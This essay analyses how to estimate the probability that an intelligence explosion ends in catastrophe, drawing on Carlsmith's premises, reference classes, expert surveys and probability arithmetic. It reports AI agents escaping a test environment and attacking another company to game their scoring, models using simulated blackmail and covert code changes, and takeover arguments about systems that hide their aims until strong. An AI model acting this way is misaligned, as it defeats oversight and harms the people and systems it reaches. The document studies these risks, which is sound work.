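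He also had to picture the safeguards that would exist at the time, which may be better or worse than today's. This is easy to get wrong, because an explosion is evidence about the safeguards. Suppose Cora gives governments a 0.5 chance of agreeing on strict rules for AI development. She gives an explosion a 0.2 chance with the rules and a 0.8 chance without them, which averages to her p of 0.5. Out of 1,000 futures, that makes 100 explosions with the rules and 400 without. She expects 10 of the first group and 240 of the second to end in catastrophe, so her q is 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5. Averaging the two levels of danger, 0.1 and 0.6, would give 0.35, which is too low because four-fifths of the explosions happen in futures without the rules.

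### The routes to catastrophe

Much of the writing on q concerns loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people cannot stop them. But an explosion could also end badly even if AI did exactly what it was told. A terrorist group might misuse it to design a pathogen. A few people might use obedient AI systems to seize lasting power. Or a government might attack a rival whose AI was about to pull far ahead, starting a nuclear war.

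Experts take these other routes seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Even assuming that the world adopted practical safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for five of the risks. These included weapons and cyberattacks, as well as the centralisation of power. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, as catastrophic. That threshold is far lower than the one used here, so none of these figures can serve as an estimate of q. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that most of the 103 AI researchers whom the news site Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in the effects of its spread on society.

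Here is how Cora might divide her 500 futures with an explosion:

| Route | Futures | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to AI systems | 180 | 0.36 |
| Misuse that kills everyone | 40 | 0.08 |
| War that kills everyone | 30 | 0.06 |
| Total counted in q | 250 | 0.50 |
| Permanent human dictatorship (not counted) | 50 | 0.10 |

If she counted only loss of control, her q would fall to 0.36 and her explosion risk would fall from 25% to 18%. Her figures for misuse and war are high, given that a pandemic or nuclear war would count only if it left no survivors. Another forecaster might put both close to zero. The agreed definition excludes the dictatorships.

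The routes also interact. If researchers found a reliable way to make AI systems obey, many of the 180 futures in the first row would end well, but some would move to the other rows, because an obedient system is also more useful to a terrorist or a dictator. A forecaster who expects that research to succeed should therefore raise the counts in the other rows as well as lower the count in the first.

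### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can estimate the probability of loss of control by building a chain of conditions, as for p. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The first premise concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion.

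| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
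| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% because he distinguishes giving a system exactly the right aims from making it safe in practice. He expects the first to be very difficult with methods that select for good behaviour without controlling what produces it. But a system with imperfect aims may still be safe if developers limit its abilities and circumstances, and training hard against visible power-seeking may help a lot. He also gives the fifth premise 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control. He thinks people might well contain the problem at that stage.

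The result, about 5%, is unconditional. It includes the 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, in which case this kind of catastrophe cannot happen. To get the probability of catastrophe given that people can build them, a forecaster divides out the first premise:

0.051 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.079

Multiplying the other five probabilities gives the same answer, so the conditional probability is about 8%, more than 1.5 times the figure people usually quote.

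In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new values for the premises. Raising only the first premise, which concerns when such systems will arrive, could have brought the total to at most 7.9%. So he must have become more pessimistic about what happens once people can build these systems, and his conditional figure must also have passed 10%.

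Even so, that figure isn't q, because Carlsmith conditions on advanced agentic systems being feasible to build, not on an explosion. They could be feasible for decades while AI improved at an ordinary pace, or while nobody chose to build them. Carlsmith also says he put less emphasis on rapid self-improvement than some other writers. And an explosion could come from AI systems that are excellent at research but do little planning of their own, so it wouldn't guarantee his first premise.

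He does explain why speed would matter. If capability rises very fast, the world has less time to learn from early failures and correct them, there is more upheaval in general, and a lead of a few months becomes a much larger advantage. All of this should raise the later probabilities. Cora might put the chance that the systems in an explosion are agentic at 0.95, and then use 0.6, 0.85 and 0.75 for the third, fourth and fifth premises. The sixth is true by definition for her, because permanent loss of control already counts as a catastrophe. Her chain gives

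0.95 × 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.36

which is the first row of her table. No single one of these changes is dramatic, but together they make the answer more than four times Carlsmith's original 8%.

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. With low and high values for the premises, his total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. He regards the total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. He leaves out misuse and the seizure of power by people.

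### Reference classes

A forecaster can also start from how often similar events in the past ended in disaster. Freitas-Groff did this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). No past event closely resembles the arrival of such AGI, so he collected several classes of events that partly resemble it.

One reference class is the arrival of a much more capable species. Freitas-Groff looked at how many large animal species died out soon after humans reached their land, and at similar cases. The share of species that went extinct ranged from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. Another class is known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovae, for which his highest estimate was 0.056%.

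A third class is earlier inventions that people had reason to fear. None caused human extinction, but the chance for the next one is not therefore zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard correction, which in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimated chance for the next is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

His estimates for this class run from 0.61% to 6.33%, close to what the formula gives for 81 and seven inventions respectively. The tenfold difference depends on how many inventions someone counts as threatening.

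Taken together, the classes gave Freitas-Groff a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He also estimates that AGI would come to control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to humans, based on figures such as the share of land that humans use, the share of assets that companies and governments hold, and the share of work that machines could do. This second range is not a probability of catastrophe, because people might hand over those resources willingly and be better off. He thinks the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of control, should lie between these two ranges.

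Critics of the method object that two sides can keep proposing different reference classes without settling which is right. Carlsmith points out that people can shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, which is a reason to be more optimistic than the comparison with species suggests. Freitas-Groff found that the estimate gets more worrying the more weight one puts on what humans did to other animals. He intends his figures as a starting point and suggests adjusting them for the strength of the arguments.

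Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora all start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which lies between his highest average for extinction (4%) and his lowest for control (16%). Ada needs no further evidence. To reach 0.5, or even odds, Cora needs evidence that is 9 times as likely if an explosion would end in catastrophe as if it would not. Ben needs evidence 36 times as likely, since 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. That is a lot to expect from arguments about an event nobody has seen, though it is not absurd if Ben thinks an explosion differs greatly from everything in the reference classes.

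### What experts say about catastrophe

Surveys have produced many more estimates, but they asked different questions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked every participant to assume that machines would at some point outperform people at every task. Participants then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a newer round of the survey, answered in December 2024 by 10% of the researchers invited. That round asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, without first asking participants to assume that machines would outperform people at every task.

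In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a similar question before a summit on existential risk. Between May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) collected forecasts from a standing panel of experts and from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries.

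| Survey | Outcome | By | Assumes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extremely bad, such as extinction | Long run | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, from Portfolio | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No date | Nothing | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | 2100 | Nothing | Median 25%, mean 34% |
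| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median expert 10% |
| The same panel | The same | 2100 | Slow AI progress | Median expert 2% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, from Omni | Extinction or comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | Nothing | From low to 60–80%, some gave no estimate |

None of these figures is conditional on an explosion. The closest is the panel's rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. An explosion could bring that about, but so could several more years of fast progress, and an explosion in 2040 would fall outside the scenario. The outcome also differs, since it is defined by a number of deaths rather than a permanent loss. By 2050, the three forecasters' deadline, the median expert put the chance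 of that outcome at 5% in the rapid scenario, which is half of Ada's q, and 1% in the slow one.

The same panel's estimates depend heavily on the size of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, but that threshold is so low that the figure is almost no help in estimating q.

The same unconditional answer implies very different values of q depending on the respondent's p. If a safety leader who gave the median answer of 25% thinks AI can cause a catastrophe only through an explosion, her q is 0.25 divided by her p. That is 0.5 if her p is 0.5, but only about 0.28 if her p is 0.9. The most pessimistic answers allow a narrower range of values for p and q. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg told Svenska Dagbladet that the risk was 60–80%. Under the same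 assumption, even the lower figure requires both p and q to be at least 0.6, since neither can exceed 1.

Respondents may also treat conditions less carefully than the arithmetic requires. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% on the assumption that machines outperform people at everything. A separate question on extinction or a similar loss of power, without that assumption, had a mean of 16.2%. Assuming that the dangerous technology exists should raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. The first figure may be lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Another question specified human inability to control AI as the cause of extinction. Slightly more respondents answered 10% or above to this question than to the one about AI advances in general (51% against 47%), even though it covers fewer ways to go extinct. Different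 people answered the two questions and the gap is small, so chance could explain it, but a vivid description of the cause can also make an outcome seem more likely.

The choice of respondents makes an even bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. People attend such events, or make a career of AI safety, because the subject worries or interests them, so the 25% from the February survey can't represent expert opinion in general. At the other extreme, Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median probability given for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

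Individual estimates need the same care. Semafor reported that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC a 10% risk of human extinction seemed not unreasonable, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the timeframe as potentially within a decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Neither figure assumes an explosion. If either man thinks only an explosion could lead to extinction so soon, his q must be higher than the number he gave.

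Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of superintelligence at about 50%. This estimate is also unconditional, so it is closer to the product of p and q than to q. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes him explaining that he had concluded the risk was between 10% and 90%, did not trust himself to be more precise, and decided that the honest thing was to give the middle of the range. His 50% is therefore much less informative than it seems.

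Some estimates are conditional on something other than an intelligence explosion. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% risk of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His condition resembles an explosion with few safeguards. To use either number as q, a forecaster would have to average it with a lower one for explosions in which governments or companies had taken precautions.

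A low number can be just as misleading. *Svensk professor om AI-risken*, in Dagens PS, reports that the computer scientist Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University considers the risk to humanity low but impossible to exclude, and expects AI to advance more slowly from now on. Someone with his expectations might have a low p and, like Ben, a high q.

### The case for a high q

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that catastrophe is nearly certain. They start from the fact that developers don't write down a modern AI system's aims. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the tasks it gets, and many different aims could produce that behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because calories helped their ancestors survive.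 People later invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to depart from their training in similarly strange ways once they have new options.

Next, they argue that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere. A superintelligence with aims unrelated to human welfare would therefore have reason to take over, even if it hated no one. They think it would succeed, even though nobody can say how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. They add that developers would have only one try, because methods tested only on systems too weak to take over would have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

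Carlsmith's analysis contains replies to most of these steps. Many aims fit the training, but they need not be equally likely, and training strongly against power-seeking may remove much of it. Systems that seek power would probably fail many times, with increasing harm, before one succeeded, and each failure could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. Taking over would also take time because it requires laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

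Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable system with long-term aims would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, so the early failures might come only from less capable systems. Carlsmith accepts part of this reply. An intelligence explosion makes the problem worse, because it could turn a weak system into a strong one within months. The argument from gradual correction is therefore weaker for q than for AI risk in general. How closely training controls a system's aims remains an open question, and the book's analogies do not establish that the control is always too weak.

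Even someone who accepts the whole argument should not set q at 1, because the argument is about superintelligence and an explosion could stop short of it. The standard for Ada, Ben and Cora requires three years of progress within twelve months. If Ben thinks such an explosion has a 0.8 chance of leading to superintelligence by 2050, and that superintelligence has a 0.95 chance of being fatal, the probability of catastrophe by this route is 0.76. The remaining 0.04 of his q of 0.8 would have to come from other routes.

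### The case for a low q

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of advanced AI much as they have with other powerful technologies. They object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophes, but their argument gives reasons for a low q.

They distinguish intelligence from power. A system can affect the world only through the access it has, and organisations give a new technology important work gradually, after it has proved reliable at less important tasks. Laws, habits and the consequences of mistakes slow adoption, most of all where safety matters. On this view, an intelligence explosion inside the data centres would not immediately give AI much more influence outside them, and people would have years to notice problems.

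They also don't think safety has to depend on giving AI exactly the right aims. Engineers can restrict what a system can access, monitor its actions, build in automatic shutdowns, and use other AI systems to check its work. Banks and nuclear plants don't rely on perfectly loyal staff either. Ada's q of 0.1 could come from this reasoning.

The other side doubts that companies would stay cautious under competition. If safety makes a system slower or less able, companies that accept more risk will gain on those that accept less. Carlsmith expects pressure on everyone to follow the least responsible. A system that behaves well to gain trust would also pass the trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Slow adoption offers little protection against a system that breaks into computers, because it can do so whether or not their owners have adopted it.

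A forecaster who thinks slow adoption would prevent an explosion by depriving AI companies of money and data has a reason to lower p. She cannot also use this to lower q, because q assumes that the explosion happened. She can lower q if she also thinks that, even after an explosion, AI would need a long time to turn its abilities into power. That claim seems fairly strong for factories, armies and hospitals, but weak for anything an attacker can reach through a network.

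Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, but others were less confident.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

Events in 2026 tested some of these arguments in a limited way. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports their findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test scored them so that they could cheat on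 it. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models got into real computer systems from test environments run by other organisations. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, Anthropic said the tests had deliberately left out the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards and that misconfigured environments had contributed.

These incidents are evidence for one step in the argument for a high q, because the agents started gaining access that nobody had given them while pursuing only a high score. The incidents also give reason to doubt that ordinary engineering will keep AI contained, since the companies involved were among the most experienced in the world and were running safety tests at the time. Those who side with Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that these were ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies, and that incidents with the safeguards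 switched off are weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

The incidents are poor evidence for the last step, in which AI permanently takes power from humanity. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger later said the risk from today's models was low. Estimating a rate from a handful of incidents is also hard without knowing how many tests passed without one.

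Suppose Ada thinks such incidents were twice as likely if an explosion would end in catastrophe as if it would not. Her odds of catastrophe would rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and her q from 0.1 to about 0.18, unless she had already taken the incidents into account when she chose 0.1. She should also consider how companies and governments respond. Carlsmith gave his fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected people to see warnings and act on them. Ada's q should come back down if companies make lasting changes, and rise further if they return to their old pace after a few weeks.

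AI may also speed up alignment work. An explosion would supply huge numbers of AI researchers, some of whom could work on making the next systems safe. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic already uses AI to automate alignment research and has built tools that search its models for deception and other faults. In the company's controlled tests, frontier models have resorted to simulated blackmail, changed code covertly and assisted fraud. Automation helps a company look for such behaviour on a much larger scale before release, but the company must still remove the faults it finds. Christiano says that developers who penalise cheating sometimes get a model that cheats more cleverly, and Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

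AI agents are likely to do best at alignment problems where a score shows whether a method works. Success on these problems would show that AI can speed up part of the research, and should lower q a little. It would not show that the method still works on a system clever enough to recognise the test, which is the case that matters most after an explosion. This is a practical worry because the agents in the Hugging Face attack went to great lengths to learn how their evaluation worked. If agents doing alignment research treat a measure of safety in the same way, they could produce excellent scores and an unsafe system. A method developed by such agents would be stronger evidence for a low q if human experts could check it without relying on the score and it kept working as the models became more capable.

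## Multiplying the two numbers and testing how sensitive the answer is

The explosion risk is pq, where p is the chance of an intelligence explosion and q is the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Multiplying the two is quick, but it takes longer to find out how much the answer would change if one input were wrong, and whether the product leaves anything out. The table gives pq, in per cent, for inputs from 0.01 to 0.9.

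| | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 40 | 64 | 72 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 45 | 72 | 81 |

The product is never larger than the smaller input. Someone who is sure that p is at most 1% doesn't need to estimate q, because no value of q would take the explosion risk above 1%. A risk above 50% requires both inputs to be above 50%.

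Wide ranges for the inputs give an even wider range for the product. A commenter on Nielsen's post made an early version of this estimate. He put the probability of the Singularity at 1% to 50%, guessed the same range for the chance that it would wipe out most life on Earth, and got 0.01% to 25%. Each input varies by a factor of 50, so the product varies by a factor of 2,500. Few people would defend either end of that range, though, since each requires an extreme view on both questions.

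### How much each input matters

Raising either input by some proportion raises the product by the same proportion. If Ada raises her p by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.88, her explosion risk rises from 8% to 8.8%. Raising her q by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.11, has the same effect.

Changes in percentage points work differently. With the other input held fixed,

change in pq = q × (change in p)

change in pq = p × (change in q)

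Raising p by ten percentage points increases Ada's risk from 8% to 9% but Ben's from 8% to 16%, because the change in p is multiplied by q, and Ben's q is much larger than Ada's. Raising q by ten points instead adds 8 points to Ada's risk and 1 point to Ben's.

If both inputs change, their separate effects don't quite add up to the total change. When Cora raises both of hers from 0.5 to 0.6, her risk rises 11 points, from 25% to 36%. Each change alone would add 5 points, and the remaining point is the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.1.

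A forecaster can use this to decide where more research would help. Suppose Ada thinks her p could reasonably be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 and her q anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2. The range for p is wider in percentage points, but it only moves her risk between 7% and 9%, while the range for q moves it between 4% and 16%. Even if she were certain that an explosion was coming, her risk would rise only to 10%, so she should spend her time on q. Ben is in the opposite position and would learn more from studying p.

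### The branch without an explosion

The product covers only catastrophes that follow an explosion. AI could also cause one without it, for example if people gradually handed over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. Let s be the probability of an AI catastrophe given that no explosion occurs. Then

total risk = pq + (1 − p)s

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the same kind of sum. It adds the chance of a permanent loss in futures with a civilisation-scale disaster to the chance in futures without one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that leaving out the second group means assuming its risk is zero. Their formula doesn't give p or q directly, because it divides futures by whether a disaster happens rather than whether an explosion does. They also argue that self-improving AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe,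 and if it isn't necessary, s must be above zero.

Suppose all three forecasters set s at 0.02. In Ada's forecast, 200 of 1,000 futures have no explosion, and 4 of those end in catastrophe. In Ben's, 900 have no explosion, and 18 of those end in catastrophe. Their total probabilities of catastrophe are 8.4% and 9.8%, so they no longer tie. Cora's total is 26%.

Rearranging the formula shows when p matters:

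total risk = s + p(q − s)

If q is higher than s, everyone faces at least the background risk s, and an explosion adds the difference, q − s. So p affects the total only through that difference. If an explosion were exactly as dangerous as its absence, a forecaster could ignore the debate about p. If q were lower than s, a higher p would reduce the total risk. For example, with a q of 0.05 and an s of 0.08, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the total from 7.4% to 6.5%. That would be an unusual view, but someone might hold it if she thought a sudden shock would prompt people to act in time and a slow loss of control would not.

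Here is what ten extra percentage points on each input would add to the three totals, in points:

| | Total risk | Ten points more on p | Ten points more on q | Ten points more on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8.4% | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 9.8% | 7.8 | 1 | 9 |
| Cora | 26% | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |

Ben's total is nine times as sensitive to s as to q. Like many sceptics about an explosion, he has thought hard about how bad one would be but hardly at all about the 900 futures without one. He has little to guide him there, and the nearest published figure is probably the 1% by 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave for a scenario of slow AI progress. But that panel was counting deaths, and the 900 futures also include some where progress is quite fast but falls short of an explosion.

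The formula also gives the value of preventing an explosion. If a treaty cut Ada's p from 0.8 to 0.4 and changed nothing else, her total risk would fall by 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.02), or 3.2 points. This is less than the 4 points given by the product alone, because a catastrophe would still happen in some of the futures without an explosion.

In practice a treaty would probably change q as well, and could raise it. Suppose it prevents 200 of Cora's 500 explosions, and only 50 of those would have ended in catastrophe. That leaves 300 explosions and 200 catastrophes, so her q rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Judged by q alone, the treaty would seem to have backfired, yet her risk of catastrophe from an explosion falls from 25% to 20%, and her total risk from 26% to 21.4%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect in their own formula, where preventing the more recoverable disasters makes the remaining ones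 look worse.

### How many steps a chain should have

Both p and q often come from multiplying the probabilities in a chain of conditions. A commenter objected that adding steps lowers the result. Nielsen replied that splitting a step should leave the result unchanged, but the commenter's complaint was really about how people choose the numbers. If they give every doubtful step a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, a determined sceptic can keep lowering the result by finding more steps. The commenter listed about eight, covering the invention of suitable software, the hardware to run it, someone with the permission and motive to put the two together, and a run long enough for the system to develop.

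Nielsen answered by multiplying some of the steps and putting the result into plain words, to test whether the estimates were consistent. Suppose a sceptic adds four steps between building human-level computers and letting them operate freely, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The product is 1/16, so the sceptic is claiming an almost 94% probability that such machines, once built, would stay locked away. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked away for long. Similarly, the low values for the longer chain, each of which had looked modest by itself, implied a 99% probability that nobody would run a working AI once someone had designed it.

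Yudkowsky named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes his argument that people can make anything look improbable if they refuse to assign probabilities that sound overconfident. If someone never gives a step more than 80%, the product can be at most 51% for three steps, 26% for six, and 11% for ten, however likely the event really is. If the event's true probability is 50%, the probabilities of six steps have to average about 89%.

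The standard example is Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination in 2016. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass. At even odds for each, the chance of passing all six is 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since improbable things happen. Arbital cites better evidence from the betting markets, which gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination in late March. That corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention if he did. Someone who had read about overconfidence might have immediately rejected the 90% as too high.

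Another part of the fallacy is estimating later steps without fully supposing that the earlier ones happened. Suppose the beads in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that the first bead drawn is blue is one in three. The chance that the first three are all blue is also one in three, not one in 27, because once the first is blue the others must be too. Steps towards catastrophe may be linked in the same way. In Carlsmith's chain, sudden jumps in ability could make it harder both to build safe systems and to contain unsafe ones. A forecaster who supposes that the early safeguards failed, when she expected them to work, should also revise her estimates for the later steps.

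Using several steps can still be reasonable. jefftk wrote a blog post estimating whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called it an egregious case of the multiple stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk accepted that people can misuse the method but argued that this doesn't make it invalid. Carlsmith cautioned that using too few steps can also mislead. People who hear a single vivid story about an AI takeover may overlook how many separate things have to go wrong, and may give the story more credence than they would give to its parts.

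An extra step belongs in the product only if it is a further condition that must be met for an explosion to happen. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, questions the accepted view that every extra step in reasoning increases the potential for error, just as a longer list of conditions is less likely to be met in full. People consult experts, check proofs and gather more evidence to become more reliable, even though each of these adds a step. If Cora checks her p against a second method, her reasoning becomes longer, but an explosion does not require anything more to happen.

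### Routes that the chain leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises can give too low an estimate even when each probability is right, because the chain covers only one route to an outcome that may have others. Participants in a workshop on Carlsmith's model noticed that some kinds of takeover fit poorly with his premise that misaligned systems cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. AI systems might gain power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or people might hand power to a system that appeared to be safe. Neither route has to involve damage on that scale, so giving the premise a low probability would wrongly discount both.

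Sienicki and Sienicki raise a similar objection to multiplying an AI system's capability, autonomy, external access and other traits into a single score. The score would be zero for any system with no autonomy, even though a person could use such a system to do great harm.

The remedy is to estimate the routes separately and combine them, but this allows the opposite error. Suppose a forecaster lists six routes to catastrophe and gives each a modest 0.2. Adding them gives 120%, which is impossible. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If all six depend on the same underlying failure and always happen together, it is only 20%. Someone who wants a high answer can keep listing routes just as a sceptic can keep listing steps. For two routes, the correct rule is

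P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the last term is the one people forget. Cora avoided the problem in her estimate of q by assigning each of her 250 catastrophes to a single route, so that no future counted twice.

### When the inputs are themselves uncertain

So far each forecaster has had one value for p and one for q. Many people would rather say that these values depend on what the world is like. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI research is both easy to automate and hard to control, or that it is neither.

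| | p | q | pq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to automate, hard to control | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Hard to automate, easy to control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.23 |

Her explosion risk is the average of the last column, 23%. Multiplying her average p by her average q gives only 15%, because it ignores the fact that the two are high together. The missing part is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. To find it, take the distance of each p from the average p, multiply it by the distance of the matching q from the average q, and average the results. Here both worlds give 0.08 (0.4 × 0.2 in one, −0.4 × −0.2 in the other), so the covariance is 0.08. In general,

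average of pq = (average p × average q) + covariance

which here is 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23.

This does not contradict the product rule. The rule needs the probability of catastrophe given an explosion, and 0.3 is not that probability. Of 1,000 futures, 500 belong to each world. The dangerous world has 450 explosions and 225 catastrophes, and the other has 50 explosions and 5 catastrophes. In total, 230 of the 500 explosions end in catastrophe, so the right q is 0.46. An explosion would itself be strong evidence that she lives in the dangerous world, and q has to take that into account. Her risk is then 0.5 × 0.46, again 23%. (Cora's estimate with and without strict rules on AI, which gave her a q of 0.5 instead of 0.35, worked in the same way.)

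The covariance can also be negative. Perhaps AI can take over research only after someone has found a way to make it reliable, and the same discovery makes it safe. If the high value of q occurred with the low value of p, the two products would be 0.09 and 0.05, and the risk would be 7%, less than half of the 15% from multiplying the averages. Nobody has good evidence on the size or even the direction of this effect, but it can easily change the answer more than raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 would.

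A forecaster who estimated q by imagining an explosion and asking what would follow should not add a covariance term, because her q already includes it.

### A simulation that reduced the risk to 1.6%

Another way to combine the two worlds is to take the geometric mean of 0.45 and 0.01, which is the square root of their product. This gives 6.7%, far below the arithmetic mean of 23%. A similar choice explains much of why one well-known estimate of AI risk is low.

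The estimate comes from an entry in an AI forecasting contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, leading from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe in which AI is out of human control. A computer then picked one answer at random for each step, possibly from six different people, and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times.

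Most of the products were small. If five steps get 0.6 and one gets 0.1, the result is below 1%, and higher answers to the other steps can't make up for the 0.1, because multiplying by a probability never raises the product. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or more. The author summarised them by converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. This gave 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the typical answers to the six questions.

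The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%, six times as high. The right summary depends on what the results represent. The author described them as worlds people might be living in, some with a low risk and some with a high one. In that case, the ordinary average is the chance of catastrophe. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so 1.6% is too low.

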